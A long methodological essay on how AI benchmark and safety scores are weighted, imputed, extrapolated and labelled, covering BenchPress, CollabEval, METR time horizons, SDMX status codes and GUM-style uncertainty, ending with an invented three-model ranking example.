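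The rest comes from the choice of weights, and publishers can test this by trying others. GPT-5 equals or beats Grok-4 on all five HELM Safety benchmarks, so no set of weights could put Grok-4 ahead. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is less secure. Claude scores higher on BBQ (0.99 against 0.97) and would overtake GPT-5 if BBQ had more than half the weight and the other four benchmarks shared the rest equally. Few people would choose such weights, so the order is fairly safe. If a modest change in the weights reverses the order, the publisher should report a tie.

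## How are missing results estimated, and how large are the errors?

Most pairings of a model and a test have no score. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public database Every Eval Ever covers only 15% of possible model-test pairs, and that 59% of pairs of models have no benchmark in common. Anyone who wants to compare those models has to estimate the missing scores or work around them.

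### Why results are missing

Many results are missing because evaluations are expensive and slow. A single evaluation can cost thousands of dollars and take several days (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*). METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to estimate one model's time horizon.

Outsiders also can't test a model without access to it, and some results for new models are missing because nobody has run the tests yet. In September 2026, METR's public page still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models, and it publishes a figure only when it is confident in it. That policy is sensible, but it probably makes models too strong for METR's tasks more likely to be missing.

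Some results are lost. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on controlling what models refuse, was missing 109 files of refusal scores for HarmBench and 112 for a similar test. It reports a combined refusal score only where all the component scores exist.

A developer may also have run a test, disliked the result and left it out. Outsiders usually can't tell this apart from the innocent reasons for a missing result.

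### Skipping a gap is also a choice

Suppose a model scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 on three safety tests, for an average of 0.75. If the developer never publishes the last result, the average of the other two is 0.925, and the model looks much safer.

Skipping the missing test gives the same average as filling it in with 0.925, the average of the others. A publisher that skips gaps is therefore making an estimate, and a fairly optimistic one if developers tend to withhold their worst results. Without any assumption about the third test, its score could be anything from 0 to 1, so the average could be anything from 0.62 to 0.95.

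In one real example, Grok-4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench but averaged 0.95 on the other four HELM Safety benchmarks. Someone who had only those four scores would have had no reason to expect such a low HarmBench score.

Comparing models only on the tests they share avoids this kind of estimate, but a developer can still benefit from withholding a weak score, because doing so removes that test from its rivals' totals too.

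### Kinds of estimate

| Estimate | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up from a subset | Running 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions | The 100 are a representative sample |
| Carrying over a result | Using GPT-5.5's safety scores for GPT-5.5 Pro | Nothing that differs between them affects the behaviour |
| Imputing from other tests | Predicting a coding score from maths and science scores | The tests rise and fall together, for this model as for others |
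| Extrapolating | Estimating success on 30-hour tasks from shorter ones | The pattern continues beyond the range tested |
| Expert judgement | Asking an engineer how long a task would take | The expert's past guesses were about right |

The error is easiest to calculate for a random subset, where the usual margin of error for a sample applies.

There is no such formula for carrying over a result from one model to another, which testers often do within a model family or from an early checkpoint to the released version. Zeng and Papailiopoulos have indirect evidence on when this works. Their predictions got worse when they removed models with very similar scores from their data. Removing models from the same developer had a weaker effect that narrowly missed their threshold for significance. This suggests that a related model is a good guide if it has scored similarly on other tests, and that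 having the same developer adds less. Models that score similarly on capability tests may still differ on safety if the developer changed the safety training in between.

### How BenchPress fills in a table

In June 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research presented BenchPress, a method for predicting every missing score in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the table's 11,172 cells (23.3%) contain a published score. Before the researchers dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, scores filled 7.6% of the cells.

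BenchPress works in five steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)). This stretches the ends of the scale, as Epoch AI's formula does.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models' scores vary, is 1.
3. Calculate how far each model is above or below average on the tests it has taken, and adjust for each benchmark's average too.
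4. Give each model two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark two numbers, v₁ and v₂. Choose them so that u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ accounts as well as possible for what step 3 leaves unexplained, with a penalty that keeps the numbers small.
5. Add up the parts for each empty cell and convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose models average about 60% on a coding benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the stretched scale. For a new model that is one standard deviation better than average on other benchmarks, the method would predict 77%. If step 4 indicates that models with its profile are 0.3 standard deviations weaker at coding, the prediction falls to 72%.

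The computer alternates between the models' numbers and the benchmarks' numbers because it can't solve for both at once. It holds one set fixed while it finds the best values for the other, then swaps, and repeats until the values settle.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two numbers per model because two gave the most accurate predictions of hidden scores. In their analysis of the completed table, the main factor was general capability. The other mostly separated models that do well at coding and long documents from those that do well at competition maths and web research. They also report that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation among models, but this is weaker evidence than the test on hidden scores. The figure comes from small blocks of the table with no gaps, such as one with 13 benchmarks and only six models, and two factors will explain a lot of the variation among six models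 in almost any data.

### How large BenchPress's errors are

To measure the error, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, predicted them from the rest of the table, and repeated this with different random splits. The median error was 4.6 points. The error was about forty times as large for the hardest model to predict as for the easiest.

Predictions were more accurate for models that had many published scores and closely resembled other models, and for benchmarks with scores from many models. They were less accurate for benchmarks on which models' scores differ widely. The researchers trained a small program to rank predictions by their likely error, using signals like these and how much several prediction methods disagree. For the 20% of predictions ranked most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points.

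They also give a 90% prediction interval for each score, calibrated on scores they had hidden. If the empty cells resemble the hidden ones, about 90% of the true scores should fall inside their intervals. With 8,568 empty cells in the table, more than 850 true scores would fall outside, and readers could not tell which ones.

Given a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, BenchPress estimates the rest of its results with a median error of 3.93 points. This figure needs caution because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same table of results on which they measured the error, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error.

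A test of BenchPress on 27 models, using only data from before each model's release, again counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 2.57 with ten. For a model with 40 scores, ten known scores would add ten zeros to the calculation, and about two-thirds of the real predictions would have errors larger than the reported median. More known scores surely improve the predictions, but probably by less than these figures suggest.

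A language model can estimate missing scores about as well. Given the scores of five similar models, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 4.7 points when the researchers hid the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.5 points when they included them. Some of its estimates may have come directly from its training data.

The hidden scores were also all scores that somebody had chosen to publish. If developers tend to withhold weak results, predictions for the empty cells will be too high on average. Checking predictions against published scores can't detect this bias; that requires running some of the missing tests.

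### Can capability scores predict safety scores?

When sources disagree, BenchPress keeps the developer's figure, taken from the launch post if possible, then from the system card, the technical report or the model card, in that order. It uses a leaderboard's figure only if none of these has one. It also uses the configuration that the developer features most prominently. BenchPress therefore predicts roughly what a developer would announce, which may differ from what an outsider would measure.

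How much this matters is unclear, partly because the paper is inconsistent about its sources. It says in one place that roughly half of the scores come from outside the model's developer, and in another that about four in five come from the developer's own materials. Epoch AI checked GPQA scores and found no significant exaggeration, so the effect on ordinary capability benchmarks may be small. Nobody has done a comparable check for most safety tests.

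The table includes a safety category, but most of its scores are for maths, coding, tool use and knowledge. The 4.6-point error therefore mainly describes predictions of capability scores from other capability scores. One benchmark, called "Safety", is among the five most weakly linked to the general capability factor.

This fits what UK AISI and others found about safety benchmarks. How strictly a model refuses depends heavily on what its developer wanted, so two equally capable models can have very different refusal policies. HarmBench scores also vary widely between models, and BenchPress predicts that kind of benchmark worst.

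Estimating missing scores might work better with a table of safety tests. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models very similarly, so a model's score on one would be a reasonable guide to its missing score on the other, though its score on a physics test would not be.

The same error also matters more on a safety test than on a maths test. Few decisions will change if BenchPress predicts a maths score of 60% and the true score is 55.4%. But if it predicts that a model will refuse 97% of harmful requests and the model refuses 92.4%, the model complies with 7.6% of them instead of 3%, about two and a half times as many as predicted.

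### Predicting from very little data

Helm and colleagues tried to improve on methods that use only scores by also using the text of models' answers. Their method represents questions and answers as lists of numbers and compares how models responded to similar questions, so two models don't need to have answered the same ones. They tested it on two sets of results, one from HELM and one from Every Eval Ever, by hiding scores they already had. The table gives the average error in points:

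| Data left visible | HELM, scores only | HELM, with answers | Every Eval Ever, scores only | Every Eval Ever, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, about half the tasks | 10.5 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| Ten models, about half the tasks | 13.9 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| Ten models, about a fifth of the tasks | 20.8 | 17.1 | 14.4 | 10.8 |

These are mean errors, which a few very bad predictions can raise, so they aren't directly comparable with BenchPress's median. With sparse data, the average error was 11 to 21 points, which would be enough to reorder most rankings. Using the answers reduced the error in every case, though only slightly when HELM data was plentiful.

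Helm and colleagues also found that the best predictions made from dozens of other models' results, without asking the model any questions, were roughly as accurate as asking it eight questions per task. The predictions were off by 10.0 points on HELM and 6.9 on Every Eval Ever, while the plain percentage of right answers on eight questions was off by 9.2 and 8.1.

More complex software hasn't clearly solved the problem. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on more than a million artificial tables with missing entries. The network beat a simpler statistical method on an early version of the BenchPress data but lost to it on two other sets of benchmark results.

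### Correcting predictions with real runs

A tester who can do some real runs can use them to correct the predictions. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, does this within a single benchmark. Its method uses older models' results on each prompt to predict how a new model would do, then runs the new model on a random sample of prompts and measures how wrong the predictions were.

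The estimate is the average prediction over all prompts plus the average of (real score − predicted score) over the prompts that were run. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts with an average predicted score of 0.92, and the tester runs 100 of them. On those 100, the predictions average 0.93 and the real scores average 0.85, so the predictions are 0.08 too high on average. The corrected estimate is 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84.

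A tester who skipped the correction and used predictions for the other 900 prompts would report 0.91. The margin of error would also look small, because it would be calculated as if all 1,000 results had been measured. Fisch and colleagues warn against using raw predictions this way, which can introduce a bias that the margin of error doesn't reflect.

To check its predictions fairly, the method splits the real results into groups and predicts each group from the others, so the prediction for a prompt never uses that prompt's real result.

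In tests on five benchmarks, the method made confidence intervals up to 30% narrower than real runs alone would. At best, this is about the same as doubling the number of real runs. If the predictions are useless, one version of the method gives them no weight, so with enough data its estimates are no worse than those from an ordinary sample.

CollabEval is the most trustworthy of these methods because its validity doesn't depend on good predictions. But it needs results from the exact model under test on a random sample of prompts, so it can't estimate a score when nobody has run any of the test on that model. It also needs older models' results on individual prompts, which developers seldom publish for their private safety tests. And it estimates an average, so it won't reveal a rare, severe failure that the sample misses.

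### Time horizons are fitted values

A time horizon looks like a measurement, but METR calculates it from a curve. For each task, METR takes the time that skilled people needed to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe METR's original formula for the probability p that a model succeeds on a task that takes people time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

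- α reflects how capable the model is.
- β is how quickly its chance of success falls each time tasks get twice as long.

The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, whether or not any task is exactly that long. The left side is then zero, so log₂(t) = α/β.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. If β were 0.6 (a made-up value), a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. A 50% horizon is therefore of little use to someone who needs a model that almost never fails.

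Even at a model's 50% time horizon, its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times are partly estimates too. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of its 228 tasks, METR had no valid time and used an expert's estimate instead. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that counting the failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either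 direction.

The speed of progress is more certain than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's analyses, the time it takes for horizons to double never changed by more than 10%. If all the human times are twice too long, all the horizons are too, and the doubling time stays the same. But if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, the error would grow with task length, which could affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

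Estimates also depend on how difficulty is assumed to rise with task length. METR's formula treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the size of each step from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted hidden results better than METR's formula.

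### When models outrun the tasks

The 50% point is well supported when a model succeeds on some tasks of that length and fails on others. Once a model succeeds on nearly all the tasks, METR has to extend the curve past most of its data.

Suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks, and the tester has no tasks longer than that. The same result gives a 50% horizon of about 10 hours if β is 1.0, 20 hours if β is 0.6, and 44 hours if β is 0.4.

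In January 2026, METR acknowledged that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). In a separate note that month, it put the usual margin of error for its time-horizon estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, with a larger margin for the newest models (METR, 2026). In March, it reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

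Expert judgement can help when measurements are this weak, but it has to rely on the same measurements. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, though she didn't take METR's exact figure literally.

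METR's main remedy was to build longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. The update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). On the original chart, time horizons had doubled about every four months, and at that rate even a good new set of tasks will soon be too easy.

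The gains continued on tasks with checkable answers, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Applying a software time horizon to other kinds of work is a further extrapolation. In a January note, METR put horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At that ratio, a model with a 24-hour horizon for software would have one of 14 to 36 minutes for computer use.

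Some forecasters convert a capability index, such as Epoch AI's, into time horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such figures with horizons that OpenAI and Google had estimated for their own internal work. At 80% success, the converted figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of this gap may reflect a real difference in the work rather than an error in the conversion, because a company's internal work is messier than METR's tasks. Even so, the converted figures would have been badly wrong as predictions of what models can do inside those companies.

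### Choosing what to test and certifying a safeguard

Estimates are most useful for deciding which tests to run next. When two models' real scores on a benchmark differ by at least five points, BenchPress ranks them correctly 92% of the time. That is good enough for a tester who has a list of a hundred tests and money for ten. They could skip tests where the prediction is reliable and a small error wouldn't matter, and run those where the prediction interval is wide or a bad result would be serious.

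A prediction can also help a tester spot mistakes. If a model scores far lower than predicted, the scoring program may have failed to read its answers, as probably happened with Gemini's zero on BBQ. If it scores far higher, the questions may have been in its training data.

Estimates are much less suitable for showing that a model is safe. A method like BenchPress assumes that a model will resemble others with similar scores, but safety tests matter most for models that don't. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their predictions are unreliable for a model if no others in the table have similar scores.

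The problem is worse for a new safeguard, which has no test history. In Anthropic's web browsing tests, the success rate of attacks on Mythos 5 ranged from nearly 30% to zero, depending on the safeguards. A table with one row for Mythos 5 would give the same prediction for every version of the safeguards. If fifty real attacks on the updated safeguards all failed, they would rule out only a success rate above about 6%, but they would at least be evidence about those safeguards.

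## How should a report mark what was measured and what was estimated?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has published some of its Intelligence Index scores, mostly for older models, with the label "Estimate (independent evaluation forthcoming)". But its API, the interface through which other people's programs download its data, didn't clearly mark which scores were estimates. The forum post behind MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used the index to work out how much less computing power it takes each year to match an existing level of AI ability. The median answer was a 16-fold reduction. The author knew about the API problem but used the estimates anyway, and disclosed that it was unclear how the firm had arrived at them.

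In the comments, YafahEdelman objected that the early part of the trend came from a source nobody knew anything about. The author agreed that this could matter, but found nearly the same median, about 17-fold, when the analysis started in July 2024. Most scores from then on came from tests the firm had run, so the estimates probably had little effect on the result. But the author had to use release dates as a rough guide to which scores were estimates, because the data had no column showing this.

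The current documentation for Artificial Analysis's API still lists no field that marks a score as an estimate. It defines the index score as either a number or a null, an empty value that means "not measured" or "not applicable". Other fields give the colour of each company's bars in the firm's charts and flag security models with reduced safeguards.

The website's labelling was only slightly better in late October 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (Nov '24) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the model's index score of 8 appears three times, but only the one in an FAQ answer is marked "estimated". The summary at the top of the page compares the 8 with a median of 17 for similar models without marking it as an estimate.

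The firm seems to be moving away from this kind of estimate. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists "N/A" instead of a score under version 5.0.1 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4 Turbo* gives no index score and lists two tests that the firm ran, with results of 3.1% and 29.1%. For comparisons over time, the firm now has a separate Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an "item response theory estimate" of general capability. This is much better, because every number on that index is an estimate and the firm says so in the definition. But it doesn't help someone who downloads an Intelligence Index score and wants to know whether it was measured or estimated.

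### How an estimate loses its label

An estimate that isn't marked as one can be copied widely as if it were a measurement. Raschka copies each model's index score into his gallery of language model designs. If the firm's page gives an estimate because an independent evaluation is pending, he records the estimate. He states this rule in his notes, and he doesn't invent scores. In his snapshot of November 2, only 15 of 110 entries had a total under version 5.0 of the index, and he left the others as N/A. If his program fails to fetch or read a page, it stops before saving anything, so old scores can't end up in a new snapshot unnoticed.

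This is more careful than most collections of scores, but copied estimates and copied measurements go into the same field, and anyone who copies from the gallery may not read the notes.

An unmarked estimate does more damage if someone uses it to predict other scores. A method such as BenchPress, which fills gaps in a table of results, treats every number already in the table as known, so the estimate would influence its predictions for other models. The estimate could also be among the scores that researchers hide to check the method's accuracy, and they would then count it as a right answer. This might make the method look more accurate than it is, because one statistical guess often resembles another.

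### Is every score an estimate?

A statistician might object that the distinction between measured and estimated is false, because all test scores are estimates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* treats AI evaluation as inference, in which testers observe some responses and draw conclusions about the model. A tester who sends 400 harmful requests wants to know how the model handles such requests in general, and another 400 would give a slightly different score.

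"Measured" should mean that somebody ran the named test on the named configuration, even though the result may still contain error. The distinction is useful because what could be wrong with a number depends on whether the test was run.

Suppose a model refuses 360 of 400 harmful requests. Its score is 90%, give or take about 3 points, and a tester can shrink that margin by sending more requests. The developer then releases a new version with different safety training, and someone applies the 90% to it. The 3-point margin doesn't account for any change in the score between versions. Measuring that change requires testing the new version, and sending the old one another 4,000 requests wouldn't help.

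A measured score can be less accurate than an estimate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's measured score of zero on BBQ, the bias test, was almost certainly wrong, and its predecessor's 0.96 would probably have been a much closer estimate. But readers still need to know which kind of score they have, so they can check the scoring program if it was measured or what changed between the two models if it was carried over.

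Some scores are hard to classify as measured or estimated. A score from 100 random questions out of 1,000 counts as an estimate here because nobody ran the whole test, but it is a good estimate with a well-understood margin of error. Epoch AI's capabilities index is a harder case. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example from different amounts of thinking time or different hosting companies, Epoch AI uses the highest. Each score is measured, but a model's row can combine settings that nobody has used together. That is reasonable for Epoch AI's purpose of finding the upper end of what a model can do, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about the safety of one product. A report that borrows such a row should give the configuration as "best of several settings".

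### Who ran the test, and where did the number come from?

The old Artificial Analysis label combined who would run the tests ("independent evaluation forthcoming") with how the current number was produced ("estimate"). It didn't show who made the estimate or what it was based on. The firm might have put the developer's own scores into its formula or guessed from similar models, and a reader would want to treat those two numbers very differently.

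Epoch AI's benchmark index shows clearly where its scores come from. Of the 59 benchmarks, Epoch runs 13 itself, takes 32 from external leaderboards and uses developer-reported scores for 14. But one of the 32 is METR's time horizons, which are fitted values and, for the newest models, partly extrapolated. Readers can't learn this from the label "external leaderboard", though it describes the source correctly.

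A report should therefore have one field for who ran the test and another for how the value was obtained. The first field needs four options: developer, outsider, both together, or unknown. "Both together" is more common than it may seem. In METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, Anthropic ran the benchmarks and METR analysed the scores, so neither "first-party" nor "third-party" would be quite accurate. If nobody ran a test, the first field should name whoever made the estimate.

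The second field needs more options, because each kind of value can go wrong in its own way:

| How the value arose | Meaning | What should come with it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Someone ran the whole named test on the named configuration | Settings, number of prompts, margin of error |
| Adjusted | Someone changed a measured score after review | The score before and after, and the reason |
| Subset | Someone ran part of the test | How many questions, and how the tester chose them |
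| Carried over | The score belongs to another configuration | What differs between the two |
| Imputed | A statistical method filled the gap | The method, an interval, and its past errors |
| Extrapolated | Someone extended a trend beyond the data | Where the data end |
| Judged | An expert chose the value | Who, and how accurate their earlier judgements were |

"Adjusted" should have its own code because adjustments can be large. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers turned out to be faulty. Epoch AI rescales scores on that version so that the best possible result is 100%. A raw score of 40% becomes 40/57, or about 70%. Both figures are defensible, but a reader who sees 40% in one table and 70% in another could conclude that one of the publishers made a mistake or that the model improved.

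A report should mark copying separately, since people can copy any of these values. If "copied" replaced "imputed" in Raschka's gallery, for instance, readers would learn where a number came from but not that it was imputed, which is more important. A copied value should keep its original code and add the source and the date of the copy. If the original has no code, the report should enter "unknown".

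### How statistics agencies do it

Government statisticians had this problem long before AI testers did, because they often have to publish a country's figures before all the data are in, or combine reports from countries that collect data differently. Many agencies and central banks exchange data in a format called SDMX, which has a standard list of codes for the status of each value. *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) contains 23 codes, and over half have a fairly direct use in AI testing. The examples in the right-hand column are not from SDMX.

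| Code | SDMX's name for it | A comparable case in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| A | Normal value | A full run of the named test |
| E | Estimated value | A developer uses one model's safety scores for its sibling |
| I | Value imputed by a receiving agency | A leaderboard fills a gap that the developer left |
| P | Provisional value | A score published before anyone has checked the runs for cheating |
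| F | Forecast value | A prediction of next year's best time horizon |
| V | Unvalidated value | A score copied from a launch post |
| M | Missing value; data cannot exist | An image test for a model that reads only text |
| L | Missing value; data exist but were not collected | A published score that a database hasn't picked up |
| Q | Missing value; suppressed | A result that a developer redacted |
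| O | Missing value | A gap with no stated reason |
| B | Time series break | An index changes its component tests |
| X | Observation status unavailable from external organisation | A leaderboard score with no sign of how it arose |

In SDMX, a value is marked E if the agency that sent the data estimated it, and I if the agency that received the data estimated it to fill a gap. SDMX clarified this in 2019, ten years after the first version, which suggests that users had been confusing the two. Who made the estimate also matters for AI. A developer that estimates its own safety score knows what changed in training but has a reason to be optimistic, while a leaderboard that estimates the score has less at stake but much less information.

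The code P marks a provisional value, which comes from the agency's usual method and will almost certainly change later. A first score from a full test run would qualify, but a number that stands in for a test nobody has run is coded E or I. P would therefore have been wrong for the old Artificial Analysis estimates, even though a real evaluation was coming.

The code X, one of three that SDMX added in November 2025, marks values from an organisation that may not use status flags at all. It fits most of the scores people now copy from AI leaderboards. Using it would at least keep readers from mistaking a number of unknown origin for a measurement.

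The list has two weaknesses that AI testers shouldn't copy. First, SDMX acknowledges that the codes represent different concepts, combined in one list for practical and historical reasons. Second, a value can need more than one code. SDMX's online registry gives the example of an estimate that coincides with a break in methodology. With only one field, the agency has to choose which fact to report. This is another reason to record who ran the test separately from how the value was obtained.

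The second weakness is that, in some systems, the status field is optional and users can assume that an empty one means code A, "normal". SDMX's *Version 2.3 of CL_OBS_STATUS Released* restates this rule. It may be safe among statistics offices whose trained staff apply the codes routinely, but AI developers and testers have no such habit. Reuel, Chim and colleagues found that they usually leave out even basic settings, so an empty status field would usually mean that nobody had filled it in, and the default for AI results should be "unknown".

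### Uncertainty that comes from judgement

A report needs margins of error as well as the status codes, and they are harder to calculate for an estimate than for a measured score. Physicists and engineers have a convention that helps, set out in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), known as the GUM, which is the international guide to stating uncertainty in measurement. It is still in use, and the *GUM* page of BIPM, the international bureau for weights and measures, lists an amendment from 2026.

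The guide allows two ways to evaluate an uncertainty. Type A uses statistics on repeated observations. Type B uses other information, such as an instrument's calibration certificate, earlier data or an expert's judgement. ISOBudgets' *Type A and Type B Uncertainty* quotes the guide's explanation that these are two methods, not two kinds of uncertainty. Both produce standard deviations, so the results can be combined.

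Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 harmful requests, for a score of 90%. The standard deviation from sampling is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 points. That is a Type A evaluation. From past experience, the testers also think that their automatic judge could have shifted the score by up to 3 points in either direction. If every shift in that range is equally likely, the standard deviation is 3/√3, or 1.7 points, which is a Type B evaluation. If the two errors are independent, the combined figure is:

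√(2.1² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.7 points

The 95% margin is about twice this, or 5.5 points. A tester who reported only the sampling error would have given 4.2.

Suppose someone uses the 90% as an estimate for the model's next version, and earlier versions in the same family typically differed by 6 points on this test. The combined standard deviation rises to √(2.7² + 6²), or 6.6 points, and the margin to about 13. The estimate for the new version is then "somewhere between 77% and 100%". That range is too wide to be useful for a comparison with a rival's 93%, but reporting only "90%" would hide the uncertainty.

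The GUM treats judgement and statistics the same way only for uncertainties, and only after someone has stated how they arrived at each one, so it doesn't remove the need for separate labels. The 6 points in the example are only as reliable as the record of earlier versions behind them. A developer that wanted a narrow interval could assume 2 points, and nobody would notice unless it published the components separately. So a report should give both the interval and the reasoning behind it.

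### Rules for a table of results

A report should mark each value as measured or estimated in the data itself, because a footnote or a badge on a web page is lost when someone downloads the numbers, as the Artificial Analysis case shows. Every row should include who ran the test and how the value was obtained, even when it is an ordinary measured score. If only the estimates have a code, nobody can tell a measurement from an estimate whose code was lost.

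*A report should give every estimate an interval, in its own columns.* Epoch AI does this for its capabilities index, with one column for the low end of each model's confidence interval and one for the high end. Artificial Analysis does it for some scores. The example personality test result in its documentation has a transparency score of 82, with a 95% interval from 72 to 86. The much more widely quoted Intelligence Index score has no interval. An estimate probably doesn't belong in a ranking if nobody can work out an interval for it.

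*A report should distinguish "not tested" from a score of zero, and give the reason for the gap.* Artificial Analysis warns users of its API that a null never means zero, and on its GPT-4 page it gives a reason for the gaps, "No publicly available API". Other fields have gone further. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, asks for a reason when a measurement never started or didn't finish. Eionet, the European environmental data network, has different codes for data that nobody collected and data that can't exist.

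Zeros need explaining too, because several kinds of failure can produce one. On AutomationBench, a test of office software tasks, Artificial Analysis gives a task zero points if the model breaks a rule or if the run ends in an error. A buyer worried about safety would be much more concerned about a broken rule than an error. The firm handles a similar problem better in its cybersecurity index, where it publishes, alongside the score, the share of tasks that the model or its provider declined on safety grounds. Readers can then distinguish a model that refused half the tasks from one that tried them all and failed half.

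AI testers could borrow another Eionet code, which marks unusual values as confirmed. If a country reports an extremely high pollution level, an automatic check flags it, and the country can then confirm the value. Gemini's zero on BBQ would have been a good candidate for such a check, after which someone would either confirm that the model got every question wrong or remove the score from the table.

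A report should say when it has filled a gap in the scores. Averaging the remaining scores also fills the gap, as the previous section showed. The strictest policy is to leave the total empty, as Artificial Analysis does for each of its six indices for professional fields, such as law and engineering, if a model lacks any of the tests that the index needs. A publisher who prefers to keep the model in the table should mark the total as an estimate, even if most of its components were measured, and give the number of components that were estimated or missing.

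Raschka lists untested models last, which is convenient in a sortable gallery, but readers expect to find the worst model there. Putting untested models in a separate, unranked list would avoid the confusion.

A report should date every replacement and keep the old value. HL7 distinguishes a result that was amended after its final release from one that should never have existed, and notes that people may have made real decisions based on the second kind. People can also base decisions on a safety score that is later replaced. If the publisher deletes the old score, a company that relied on it can't check what it was.

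A version number alone may not be enough to identify a score. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis updated its index from version 5.0 to 5.0.1 and regraded all models on CritPt, a physics test that makes up a tenth of the total. The version field in its API leaves out the last digit, so someone who downloaded a model's score in October and again in November could get two different totals, both marked as version 5. They would need the download dates to explain the difference.

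### An invented example

The models, tests and scores below are invented. Scores are out of 100, and higher is safer. Each measured score comes from 1,000 prompts, so its margin of error is about one to three points.

| Invented data | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90 (developer, measured) | 91 (outsider, measured) | 96 (developer, measured) |
| Harmless requests answered | 86 (developer, measured) | 90 (outsider, measured) | 93 (developer, measured) |
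| Hidden instructions resisted | 95, interval 60–99 (outsider, imputed) | 85 (outsider, measured) | 78 (outsider, measured) |
| Sabotage avoided | 97, interval 88–99 (developer, carried over) | 94 (outsider, measured) | Not tested (developer refused access) |

A publisher could turn this into a ranking in at least three ways:

| Scores in the average | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every available score, including estimates | Alder, 92.0 | Birch, 90.0 | Cedar, 89.0 |
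| Each model's measured scores | Birch, 90.0 | Cedar, 89.0 | Alder, 88.0 |
| Only tests with a measured score for all three | Cedar, 94.5 | Birch, 90.5 | Alder, 88.0 |

Each method ranks a different model first. Alder comes first with the estimates and last without them, because its two highest scores are both estimates. If both estimates were four points too high, Alder and Birch would tie at 90.0. An error of that size would not be unusual, since BenchPress's median error is larger.

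Removing the estimates doesn't produce a clearly correct order, though. The second method averages different tests for different models, so Cedar benefits from having no sabotage score. The third compares the models on the same tests, but it covers only how they handle requests and drops Cedar's worst result, the 78 for resisting hidden instructions. Both scores that put Cedar first also come from its own developer, which readers can see only because the table lists the source of each score.

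Comparing two models at a time gives the firmest conclusions. Birch scores higher than Alder on both tests for which Alder has a measured score, although the one-point gap in refusing harmful requests is within the margin of error. On the three tests for which both Birch and Cedar have measured scores, Cedar averages 89.0 and Birch 88.7, so they are about level. Birch is still the better choice for browsing the web, because it leads by seven points in resisting hidden instructions.

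If the publisher had entered Cedar's missing sabotage test result as zero, Cedar's average would have been 66.8, and it would have looked like a dangerous model. Cedar would need to score 93 on that test to match Birch's average of 90.0, and nobody outside Cedar's developer knows whether it would.

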